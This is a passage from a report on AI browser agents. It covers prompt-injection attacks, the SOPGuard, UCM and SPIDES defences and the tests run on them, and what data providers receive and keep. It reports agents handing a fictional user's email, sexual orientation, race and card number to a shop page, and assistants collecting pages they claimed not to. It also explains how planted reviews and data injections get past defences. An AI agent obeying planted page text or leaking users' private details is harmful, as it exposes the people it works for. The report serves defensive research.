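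SOPGuard also misses any harm within a single site. Zverev and colleagues tested a direct message on a social network that told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The leak succeeded in all 25 runs, and SOPGuard never flagged it. But SOPGuard did interrupt a legitimate task in which the agent had to carry a product's name from one site to another to check a discount, with 33 approval requests in 25 runs. The laptop job would be interrupted in the same way.

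*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, UCM, that instead keeps untrusted text away from the acting model by replacing reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders before the model receives the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a hidden review, but that model can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so its answer can't carry an instruction to open the webmail. If the task needs the hidden text's exact wording, the user must first approve its release.

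On ten purpose-built sites, agents with UCM completed as many tasks as unprotected agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against them. But an attacker can still cause a wrong answer. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, an agent has to choose one item from a list that strangers wrote. A misleading entry can make the quarantined model identify the wrong item, and the agent then acts on it. UCM also doesn't control where private data goes.

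### SPIDES and the laptop example

SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, combines hidden text with labels for trustworthiness and permitted readers. The user keeps a list of trusted origins, meaning sites whose owners they trust, and SPIDES assumes they have accounts only on those sites. The owners label the elements of their pages in the HTML. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

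In the laptop example, suppose the three shops, the notes app and the webmail are all on the list. The labels might be as follows.

| Element | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the model receives at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop's name, price and specifications | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone | A placeholder |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | A placeholder |
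| Message in the webmail | Untrusted | The user and the webmail site | A placeholder |

The harness gives the agent's context a label of the same kind, with an integrity value I_ctx and a set of readers R_ctx. The context starts out as trusted and readable by everyone. The harness hides an element with label (I, R) when

(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊈ R

The harness hides anything that would make the context less trustworthy or restrict who may read it. The agent can ask a quarantined model about hidden text, but the answer is hidden too. It can also reveal the text, but the context then permanently takes on the text's restrictions. For example, revealing the card digits shrinks R_ctx to the user and that shop.

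Before each action, the harness checks one or both of two rules:

- Trusted Action: I_ctx = Trusted and I_arg = Trusted
- Permitted Flow: o ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_arg

I_arg is the integrity of the input the agent gives the action, such as the text it types. R_arg is the set of readers allowed to see all the hidden values in that input, and o is the origin the action targets. The Trusted Action rule holds when no untrusted text could have influenced the action. The Permitted Flow rule holds when the target site is allowed to read everything the action could disclose.

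SPIDES applies the rules according to what an action could do:

- Reading a page is always allowed.
- Opening an address, clicking or submitting a form on a trusted site requires Trusted Action, because the user may be logged in there.
- The same actions on an untrusted site require either rule, as does filling in a form on any site without submitting it.
- Running code on a page is never allowed.

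If an action fails its check, the harness asks the user to approve it.

The planted review normally fails because the agent receives a placeholder marking hidden text instead of the review itself. A review that imitates the shop's price line fails too, because the label depends on the review's position in the HTML, not its text.

Suppose the user also wants to know what customers think, and the agent reveals the review. The planted instruction is then in the context and may take over the model, but its presence also makes the context untrusted. If the agent tries to open the webmail or click "Buy Now", the action fails the Trusted Action rule because it targets a trusted site, and the user has to approve it. If the agent tries to send data to the attacker's own site, the harness can allow it only under Permitted Flow. That rule holds if the context contains only public text, so the attacker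 learns nothing private. If the agent has also revealed the card digits, the rule fails because the attacker's site is not a permitted reader.

The agent can type the specifications into the notes app and click "save" without approval. It has read only trusted, public text, so the Trusted Action rule allows both steps. SPIDES also allows the move between sites, because no stranger influenced it. If one of the shops isn't on the user's list, though, its prices are untrusted. The agent would have to reveal them to compare them, and the user would then have to approve the save.

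### A test with 56 attacks

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, and put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list. They wrote 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving information between sites, and 56 attacks, split evenly between making the agent do something in the user's account and leaking private data. They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5).

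In the 50 attacks that used planted instructions, once the text reached the acting model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's sequence of actions. An attacker can't do better than this by rewording the planted text, so the results for these attacks don't depend on how well a model resists persuasion. For the other six attacks, which were data injections, the researchers used the models' real responses because they couldn't predict every question the agent might ask about the data.

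The table gives the range across the five models. The figures for an agent with no defence, and the completion rates for SOPGuard and UCM, combine the paper's separate results for each type of task or attack. UCM+ is the researchers' own extension of UCM, which lets the quarantined model produce free text that the acting model never sees.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Average approvals per completed task |
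|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | None requested |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% | None requested |
| UCM+ | 0% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model | None requested |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

UCM blocked every planted instruction. It failed only against the six data injections, which succeeded between 43% and 63% of the time, because the quarantined model can return a false yes or number that still affects the next click. SPIDES treats such answers as untrusted, so the user has to approve any consequential action based on them. SOPGuard asked for few approvals because it didn't check most of the dangerous actions. When every defence had to give the same guarantees with at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model.

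With the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5, SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no defence, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it completed about nine points more. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of the unprotected agent's responses when it read login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept that text out of the acting model's context. The extra model calls raised the average cost per task from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

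### What the guarantee depends on

The 0% for SPIDES depends partly on a simulated user who made no mistakes. This user rejected every request the attacker had influenced in the attack runs and approved everything in the harmless runs. At 1.84 approvals a task, someone who gives the agent ten jobs a day would receive about 18 requests, nearly all of them harmless. A real user who approves out of habit would let some attacks through. UCM+ also blocked every attack, but without asking the user, so its result is stronger evidence that hiding the text works. It completed fewer tasks because its agent could never see the hidden text.

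SPIDES also needs site owners to label their pages, and MicroNet's labels were correct because the researchers wrote them. Zverev and colleagues compare this labeling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide, though often carelessly. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 short rules per site were enough to mark all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com.

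A model might be able to label pages when the owner doesn't. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from pages on those three sites, so that planted instructions couldn't influence the labelling, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the untrusted parts from the structure alone. Among other errors, it missed 5.8% of the groups of elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, but it missed none on Reddit. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trustworthy, so if a shop or a model fails to mark the review section, a planted review goes into the context and SPIDES won't stop the agent from obeying it.

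SPIDES can also allow some leaks within one site, although it stopped the attack on the social network profile in all 25 runs. It let the agent type the recovery address into the profile, since both belong to the same site, but not click "save changes". This protection works only if typing without submitting has no effect, and many notes apps save as the user types. If a hijacked agent had revealed a private note, the rules would let it type that note into one the user shares with other people.

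The rules also let a trusted context send private data anywhere, on the reasoning that no attacker influenced the decision. This lets the agent give a delivery address to a new shop without asking, but it means SPIDES doesn't catch the model's own mistakes.

None of this restricts the model provider, which Zverev and colleagues treat as trusted. Masking keeps some text off the provider's servers, because the acting model receives a placeholder instead of the card digits. But the acting model's provider still receives any text the agent reveals, and if the quarantined model is also hosted, its provider receives the hidden text whenever the agent asks about it. In the tests, the agent averaged between one and three questions about hidden text and between one and three reveals per task.

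## What does the agent send to the model provider in ordinary use?

Even with no attacker and every defence working, a browser agent that uses a hosted model sends the provider some form of the current page at every step. The harness determines what else the request contains, and the number of companies that receive it depends on the route to the model.

### One request from the laptop job

Suppose the agent has visited all three shops and has just opened the notes app to save the prices. The user is logged in to the first shop, whose product page showed their name and the last digits of their saved card. The next request could contain the following.

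| Part of the request | In the laptop job | Private data it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The harness's rules and the actions it offers | Often none, though some harnesses add the user's name and location |
| User's request | "Compare this laptop at three shops and save the result" | Anything the user typed, including a password |
| Record of earlier steps | Prices, the model's notes and past actions, and in some harnesses the earlier pages | The name and card digits from the first shop |
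| Current page | The notes app | Any other notes on display |
| Files and saved memories | A budget spreadsheet, or facts from earlier chats | Whatever the user stored there |

If the user asked the agent to look for a discount code in their webmail, the request would also include other people's data, such as the senders and subject lines in the inbox, and it might include a one-time login code. The accessibility tree also records the value of each form field, so a request can include an address that the user has typed but not yet submitted.

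In a published copy of Browser Use's browser-use library, the code that builds the message for each step takes in a summary of the browser's state, the agent's files and a description of its history. According to Tessl's *Agent Orchestration*, a reference page on the library, developers can choose which files the agent may use and limit how many history items it keeps. They can also assign a separate model to extract content from pages. If a different company hosts that model, that company also receives page content.

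Reading one long page can take several requests. AgentScope, another open harness, splits a page into chunks and sends them to the model one at a time, sometimes with a screenshot, until the model has enough information. AgentScope then trims the results of each action and adds them to the agent's memory.

### Sending the same page again

The model retains nothing between requests, so if it needs something from step 2 at step 9, the harness has to send it again. Some harnesses resend the whole earlier page. Others send only what the model extracted from it or wrote about it, so the price and the user's name might remain in the context after the rest of the page is no longer sent.

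In a hypothetical ten-step job, the standing instructions and the user's request take 2,000 tokens, each page takes 5,000 tokens as an accessibility tree, and the record of each completed step takes 200. If the harness sends only the current page, the request at step k has 2,000 + 5,000 + 200(k − 1) tokens. If it sends every page visited so far, the request has 2,000 + 5,000k + 200(k − 1) tokens.

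| Pages in each request | Tokens at step 10 | Tokens over ten steps | Times the harness sends the step-2 page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page only | 8,800 | 79,000 | 1 |
| Current page and previous four | 28,800 | 229,000 | 5 |
| All pages so far | 53,800 | 304,000 | 9 |

The ten pages contain 50,000 tokens in total, but a harness that keeps them all sends 275,000 tokens of page content because it resends earlier pages with each request. Glama's *MCP Browser Use Server*, a listing of code built on browser-use, gives a default estimate of 800 tokens per screenshot. At that size, screenshots would add 8,000 tokens over the job if each is sent once, or 44,000 if the harness keeps them all. The same code limits a request to 128,000 tokens by default. Enomoto and colleagues measured 56,653 tokens a step for HTML. At that rate, the third page would exceed the limit, so the harness would have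 to drop or shorten something.

Resending a page to the same provider reveals little new, because the provider already received it. But the page then exists in several requests, so deleting the request from step 2 would not delete the copies in later ones. If the harness changes provider during the job, the new provider receives the history as well.

### Three routes to the model

With bring your own key, the user gives the harness a key from their own account, and requests go directly from the user's computer to the provider. PageGrok, a Chrome extension that analyses web pages, offers this arrangement according to its *Privacy Policy* (March 2026 version). By default, the policy states, the extension sends page text to a model on the user's own machine. If the user chooses an outside provider, the extension sends that provider the page text and chat messages, and PageGrok's developer receives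 neither. Users of the browser-use library can also change where requests go by setting the model's address.

The harness can send the request to the agent vendor's servers, and the vendor then calls the model. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular AI assistants for Chrome, and nine worked this way. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent requests straight to ChatGPT through the user's own account. Going through the vendor means that another company receives the data, unless the vendor also runs the model, as Google does.

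When an agent's browser runs in the cloud, the company operating it handles the complete pages, including any parts that the harness leaves out of the model's context. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commercial agents, three of which ran the browser on remote servers: ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director.

An agent may send its requests through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and passes each to one of several providers, perhaps the cheapest or the first available. Both the router and the chosen provider receive the request. If the router changes provider between steps 5 and 6 of the laptop job, and the harness resends earlier pages, the second provider receives the first shop's page with the user's name and card digits, even though another company's model handled that page. A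 vendor may also use a router behind its own servers, in which case the vendor, the router and the provider all receive the request.

Encryption protects a request as it travels between these companies, but each one has to decrypt it to process it. Users may not know which route their agent takes. *PrivWeb* (2025) presents a tool that flags private information on pages before an agent uses it. In interviews and other early research with 15 people for the tool, participants often misunderstood what web agents did with their data.

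 That was a small formative study, so it can't establish how common the misunderstanding is.

### What the assistants sent

Vekaria and colleagues studied what the ten Chrome assistants collected. The assistants mostly summarise pages and answer questions, so they are simpler than browser agents, but like browser agents they capture pages for a model. The researchers used a program between the browser and the internet to decrypt and record the traffic. They tried each assistant on 20 websites, ten public and ten private (such as a health portal, an email account and a bank). On each site they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question, which made 200 tests.

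Harpa AI collected the full page on all 20 sites, although its page in Chrome's web store stated that it did not collect or sell user data. Several assistants collected whole email threads, and some sent medical records from a university health portal to their own servers. Merlin also captured what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's refund page. Collection was less complete on some private sites. On the bank's site, for example, the assistants often missed or misreported details because they failed to capture parts of the page.

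Two assistants collected less. Perplexity's extension, a separate product from Comet, sent only the page's address when the user asked for a summary. Perplexity's server then fetched the page without the user's login, so it couldn't read private pages. This method wouldn't work for an agent that has to use the user's accounts. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. An agent could do this too, but the user would have more requests to approve.

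Merlin also sent users' questions to Google Analytics, and Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another analytics service. Harpa and a small extension called Copilot, which is not Microsoft's product, sent the user's entire chat history again with every new question. None of the ten assistants monitored ordinary clicks and scrolling when not in use, though some started automatically when the user searched Google. The study dates from March 2025, and vendors may have changed their products since.

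### What browser agents shared

Ukani and colleagues tested eight full browser agents in autumn 2025, using 15 measurements. They compared each agent with the ordinary browser it was built on and counted only the additional privacy problems. They found 30, with at least two in each agent. Seven of the agents worked only with a model on a company's servers, which accounted for seven of the 30 problems. The eighth, browser-use, could also use a model on the user's machine.

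In one test, which resembled the laptop job, the researchers built an online shoe shop and asked each agent to find the cheapest pair. One product page asked for personal details, either in return for a discount or before showing the price. In some runs, the researchers had already told the agent about a fictional user called Sarah, in a saved memory or an earlier message.

Claude Computer Use, which operates a whole desktop, and Director both gave the page Sarah's email address, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible. Director also gave her credit card number, and Claude Computer Use tried to, but a safety alert stopped it. Claude for Chrome shared only her age and zip code, and only when the price was not already visible.

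The shop was the unwanted recipient in this test, but the model provider also received details about Sarah that were unrelated to the price of shoes. An agent can pass on her details only if they are in the model's context, and all three agents used hosted models.

Later work on oversharing with websites suggests that this extra context doesn't help the agent. In the SPILLAGE study, Brave researchers ran two harnesses, browser-use and AutoGen, 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay. According to daily.dev's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, the agents revealed more through their behaviour than through the text they entered, and instructions to protect privacy did not stop them. Removing data irrelevant to the task raised the success rate by up to 17.9%. *AgentTell* (2026) treats leaks through behaviour as a side channel, where an observer can work out private information from what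 an agent does without receiving it as text.

### Memories, telemetry and crash reports

Some agents save facts from one session and add them to later requests. Vekaria and colleagues tested this by searching the web as a wealthy young man in southern California who liked horse riding. They then asked each assistant yes-or-no questions about his location, age, gender, wealth and interests. ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider identified all five, and still had the information in a new tab. But Sider and Monica had answered yes to two of the five questions in a control test with no clues, so their results are weaker evidence of a stored profile.

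The browser may also retain data between tasks. In Ukani and colleagues' tests, Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director saved some browsing state, such as cookies, by default. Director did not tell users about this or let them delete the data. All but Comet ran in the cloud, so their saved state was on a company's servers.

Telemetry is usage data that software sends to its developer, separately from requests to the model. Browser Use collects telemetry from its open-source library through PostHog, an analytics company. The data may include the user's instructions, the URLs of pages visited, a record of the agent's actions, errors and final results. Browser Use says it may use this data to improve its products and to create de-identified or sanitised datasets. Another copy of its documentation, *Telemetry*, describes the data as "completely anonymized", but a user's instructions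 can contain their name or address.

Users can turn this telemetry off with one setting. Until they do, browser-use may send the finished laptop comparison to Browser Use, even if the model runs on their own computer. Crash reports can carry similar data because they record what a program was doing when it failed, which may include the address of the open page.

### Where the BrowseSafe++ pages came from

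Traffic studies can show what leaves the browser but not what a company does with it afterwards, a question Ukani and colleagues leave to future work. BrowseSafe++, a paper by Chen and colleagues, most of them from Perplexity, partly answers it. They took most of their material from pages that a deployed browser agent had read in the year to September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these pages. The team also included as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched a suspicious text pattern, for a total of 1,152,315 candidates.

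The team used a model to mask personal details before sending the pages to the three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three are hosted models, so the companies running them received the masked pages.

Because masking was not enough for publication, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the pages that the judges had kept, replacing names, contact details, addresses and brands with fictional ones while keeping the layout and any facts the task needed. Another Claude model checked that no real names or original text remained, and people inspected about 10% of the pages. The team sent failed pages back for rewriting and dropped any that still failed after three rounds.

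Most of the candidates were probably harmless, since only 5.3% of the pages the judges checked got enough votes to count as containing an injection. An ordinary page could become a candidate if the classifier made a mistake or some of the page's text matched a pattern.

A company needs examples of attacks to build better detectors, and the published pages were cleaned far more than most datasets are. But the researchers masked the pages only after collecting them, so their pipeline started with pages that could include users' personal details. The paper's ethics statement covers the masking and the risk that someone will misuse the injections, but not whether users agreed to the reuse of pages their agent had read. The paper shows that a company can keep pages for research after the agent has finished with them, including pages from email and shared documents. It doesn't establish that Perplexity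 keeps every page, or that other companies keep pages in the same way.

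## What do providers' terms allow them to do with prompts and page content?

The type of account used for a request mostly determines whether the model provider may keep a captured page, train on it or let its staff read it. The terms for consumer accounts, such as a personal Claude or Gemini subscription, generally allow the provider more than business contracts do. API accounts, which let software send requests to a model, usually come with business terms, even when the customer is one person using their own key.

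### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Claude in Chrome can fall under either kind of terms because it works with personal plans, such as Pro and Max, and with plans for organisations, such as Team and Enterprise. On personal plans, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats, including data from the Chrome extension, if the user allows it. The version for commercial customers, which has the same title, states that Anthropic does not train on their content by default but may do so if they send feedback or otherwise give permission.

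How long Anthropic keeps content also depends on the account. On a personal plan, a chat stays until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years (*How long do you store my data?*). For the API, the limit is 30 days, with some exceptions (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). If an automated safety system flags a chat under either kind of account, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

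Google's consumer terms cover Gemini in Chrome for personal accounts, and the Keep Activity setting has the largest effect on what Google does with the data. While it is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (August 2026), Google saves the user's chats and information from the sites they visit with Gemini. It may use both to train models, and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of the chats. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them, so deleting the activity doesn't delete reviewed chats, which Google keeps for up to three years.

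Turning off Keep Activity stops the training, unless the user sends feedback, and cuts storage to 72 hours. People may still read those chats for safety reasons.

Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to read. Someone typing into a chat box can follow that advice, but a browser agent captures whatever is on the page. Google also says that Gemini in Chrome may use page content that the user can't see.

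OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data since 1 March 2023 unless they opt in (November 2026 version of its data page). By default, it keeps API abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off.

### Google's free and paid API

Google also divides its API customers by whether they pay. Under an April 2025 copy of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses content from unpaid use to improve its products and machine learning, and human reviewers may read it. Someone who connects the browser-use library to a free Gemini key could easily overlook this, because they have an API account but data terms closer to those of a consumer account with Keep Activity on.

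Google doesn't use prompts or responses from paid use of the Gemini API to improve its products. Under the 2025 terms, once a customer activated billing, Google treated all their Gemini API use as paid for data purposes, including use within the free quota. A May 2024 version of the terms also gave free users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK the data protections of paid use, although Google may have changed this since.

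A paying customer can also give up the protection. Google's *Data logging and sharing* (November 2026) describes a Contributor Tier that takes up to 50% off the price of some models, including Gemini 4 Argon. In return, Google may use the project's data from those models under the unpaid terms.

According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google also keeps prompts, added context and responses from paid use for 55 days to detect violations, and authorised employees may assess flagged ones. Developers have separate logs in Google's systems, which last up to 55 days by default. Google turned these logs on by default for its main text-generation interface in projects created from 26 October 2026. They are private to the project, and the owner can turn them off, but a developer who doesn't know about them may be storing users' pages.

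The table summarises the terms for each kind of account. Anthropic's help pages are undated, and the dates for Google's unpaid and paid API terms come from the pages on training.

| Account | Trains on content by default | Usual storage time | When people may read it | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API (November 2026) | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store it longer | To enforce OpenAI's policies | Longer than 30 days if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm |
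| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Depends on the user's model-improvement setting | Until deletion plus up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training | When a chat goes to safety review | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API | No | Up to 30 days | Mainly after a safety flag | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini in Chrome, Keep Activity on (August 2026) | Yes | 18 months, adjustable | To improve services and for safety | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |
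| Gemini in Chrome, Keep Activity off (August 2026) | No, unless the user sends feedback | 72 hours | For safety, or after feedback | Longer if Google needs it for security or abuse prevention |
| Gemini API, unpaid (April 2025) | Yes | 55 days for abuse checks | To improve products | Authorised staff may assess it |
| Gemini API, paid (May 2026) | No | 55 days for abuse checks | After a safety flag | Authorised staff may assess it |

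OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose the region where it stores their content, but in many regions this doesn't cover processing. If a customer selects the UK, Canada or Japan, OpenAI stores the content there but may process it, and store it temporarily, elsewhere. It offers both storage and processing in the United States and Europe. Account details and usage statistics may leave the region whichever one the customer chooses. Google's consumer notice names Google Ireland as the company that provides Gemini in the European Economic Area, but this doesn't establish where the servers are.

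### One page under several accounts

Suppose the agent in the laptop example captures the notes page on 1 December 2026, while the user's other notes are visible. Which terms apply to those notes depends on how the user set up the agent.

If a Gemini in Chrome user has Keep Activity off, Google deletes its ordinary copy by 4 December and doesn't train on it. With Keep Activity on, Google may keep information from the page until June 2028 and train on it. If a reviewer reads the chat, Google may keep it until around the end of 2029, even if the user deletes their activity. Google logs raw page content to the account "temporarily", without saying for how long, and doesn't show it in the activity list.

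If the user switches to browser-use with a free Gemini key, Google may train on the notes and let reviewers read them. If they activate billing before the job, Google doesn't train on the notes but keeps a copy for abuse monitoring until 25 January 2027. If they then joined the Contributor Tier for the discount, Google could train on the notes.

If a user runs Claude in Chrome on a Pro plan and allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of the notes until the end of 2031. If they use their own Claude API key instead, Anthropic would normally delete the notes by 31 December 2026. A paid API key is therefore better than many personal subscriptions for an individual who doesn't want their data used for training or stored for long. But if the harness sends requests through its vendor's account, the vendor's contract with the provider applies, and the user has to rely on the vendor's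 description of what it allows.

### Microsoft, Perplexity, DeepSeek and OpenRouter

Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on consumer Copilot conversations unless users opted out, but not on data from people signed in with a work account. In 2025, Perplexity's consumer accounts had a data-retention setting, on by default, that let the company use searches to improve its models, but its enterprise contracts ruled out training.

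According to its February 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek could use people's inputs to improve its technology and stored personal data in China. The policy applies to DeepSeek's own service. Other companies can host the models DeepSeek publishes, and each host has its own terms.

In 2025, OpenRouter, which routes requests to model providers, didn't store prompts unless the customer agreed to logging in exchange for a small discount. This policy didn't apply to the providers that received them. Customers could tell OpenRouter to avoid providers that train on customer data, but if they kept the default setting, it could send a page to a provider with looser terms. All four companies may have changed their terms since then.

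### Does browsing content have its own setting?

Anthropic and Google mostly treat what the agent reads as part of the chat. On a personal Claude plan, the setting that allows training on chats also covers data from the Chrome extension. In Gemini, the Keep Activity setting covers information from websites along with ordinary questions. Google has a separate training setting, off by default, for audio, video and screen sharing in its voice assistant, Gemini Live.

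When OpenAI launched its now-discontinued Atlas browser in October 2025, it trained on the pages a user browsed only if the user turned on a separate setting to include web browsing. But permission to train on chats also covered any pages the user attached to a chat. An agent puts many pages into its context without the user choosing each one, so even a separate setting would need to define which of them count as attached.

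Users can limit the content in other ways. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, and Google doesn't train on temporary ones. Gemini users can also stop sharing a tab. However, Gemini Spark, a beta feature that can work in a browser on Google's servers, is available only with Keep Activity on.

Claude in Chrome takes a screenshot of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* (November 2026). A user who opens the panel with their webmail on screen therefore sends an image of the inbox before the agent clicks anything. The screenshot becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic saves side-panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. Anthropic may also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automated safety check.

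### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't store the content of a request after answering it, subject to stated exceptions. The provider still receives and processes the page. In *API and data retention* (November 2026), Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the answer.

Private individuals can rarely get this arrangement. OpenAI must approve each customer and sets extra requirements. Anthropic enables it for one organisation at a time through its sales team, and Google approves it for individual projects. Anthropic excludes all its consumer plans and the ordinary Team and Enterprise interfaces, so the arrangement doesn't cover the Claude in Chrome side panel. Anthropic has a separate offer for some enterprise customers of Claude Code, its programming tool.

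A company that builds its own harness has more options. Anthropic's browser use tool, which lets a developer's program operate a browser with Claude, is eligible for zero data retention because the developer's software runs the browser, rather than Anthropic. But if an organisation has zero data retention, the API rejects requests that a web page sends directly from a browser. The developer has to route them through their own server, which then also handles the user's pages.

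Zero data retention arrangements cover only some features. At Anthropic, batch processing keeps data for 29 days, code execution keeps it for up to 30, and hosted agents keep transcripts until the customer deletes them. The API doesn't block these features for customers with zero data retention, so a developer who adds one to a browser agent may not realise that the arrangement doesn't cover that feature's data.

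OpenAI's zero data retention also covers some API interfaces but not others. The Responses interface normally stores response data for at least 30 days. Under zero data retention, OpenAI turns that storage off, even if the developer's code asks for it. OpenAI lists the Conversations interface as ineligible for zero data retention, and it stores content until the developer deletes it.

Google leaves more of the work to the developer. Once it approves a developer for zero data retention, Google clears prompts, responses and identifying details before it writes its abuse logs, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (May 2026). The developer still has to turn off conversation storage, which is on by default in one interface, and delete any uploaded files. If an agent uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the prompt, contextual information and output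 for 30 days, and the developer cannot turn this off. An agent that looked up the three laptop shops this way could therefore leave a 30-day copy of whatever context went with the search. On its separate enterprise platform, Google stores search data for up to three days, and the developer cannot turn this off either, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

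### Retention for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for what it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their later versions. The requirement applies even to customers who had zero data retention, though Anthropic can authorise exceptions. A customer can allow retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

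Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and each might look harmless by itself. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These restrictions limit access, but they protect the customer less than zero data retention did, because the text still exists for a month.

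Anthropic says that when customers use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. But Google Cloud tells customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing of retained prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The two statements may describe different stages of the process, but a customer who read only Anthropic's might not expect the sharing.

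OpenAI may also withdraw models from zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that people can't review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

### What may remain under zero data retention

Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has, and may keep data when the law requires it.

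OpenAI scans image inputs for child sexual abuse material, including images that an agent sends through its computer use tool. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under zero data retention. When a harness sends a screenshot at every step, every screenshot is scanned. If the classifier mistakenly flagged a family photo in someone's webmail, a reviewer would get the whole screenshot, including any messages around the photo.

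Providers also keep short-lived caches to avoid reprocessing the same long context at each step. OpenAI may store encrypted numerical data derived from the prompt on its processing machines for up to 24 hours. Google keeps a cache in memory for 24 hours and doesn't consider this a breach of zero data retention. Anthropic also holds such data in memory for a limited time.

No provider's arrangement covers the other companies that receive the data. A tool the agent calls, a website it visits, or an analytics service the harness uses may keep its own copy.

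### Court orders

A court can require a provider to keep data that its terms promise to delete. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. The newspaper and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

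According to OpenAI, the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts, or API customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to preserve the logs it had already saved, so a user who deleted a chat in July could not rely on it being erased within 30 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified chats, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

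The case was about copyright, and the affected users were not parties to it. Zero data retention protected customers because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. A promise to delete data within 30 days protected them less, because OpenAI's terms, like Anthropic's, allow longer storage when the law requires it.

### Breaches, changes and mistakes

A provider can also expose data that it promised to protect. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. A short retention period reduces how much data a breach can expose but doesn't prevent breaches.

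Providers can change their terms after a user has chosen a product. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how the August 2025 revision allowed Anthropic to train on these chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic presented the change as a choice and extended storage to five years for users who allowed training, with 30 days for those who didn't. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. It took effect on 8 October 2025, after a short delay, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

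Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains that turning training off stops the company from using stored chats in future training runs, but the data remains in runs that have already started and in finished models. A page that an agent read before the user opted out could therefore affect a model released afterward.

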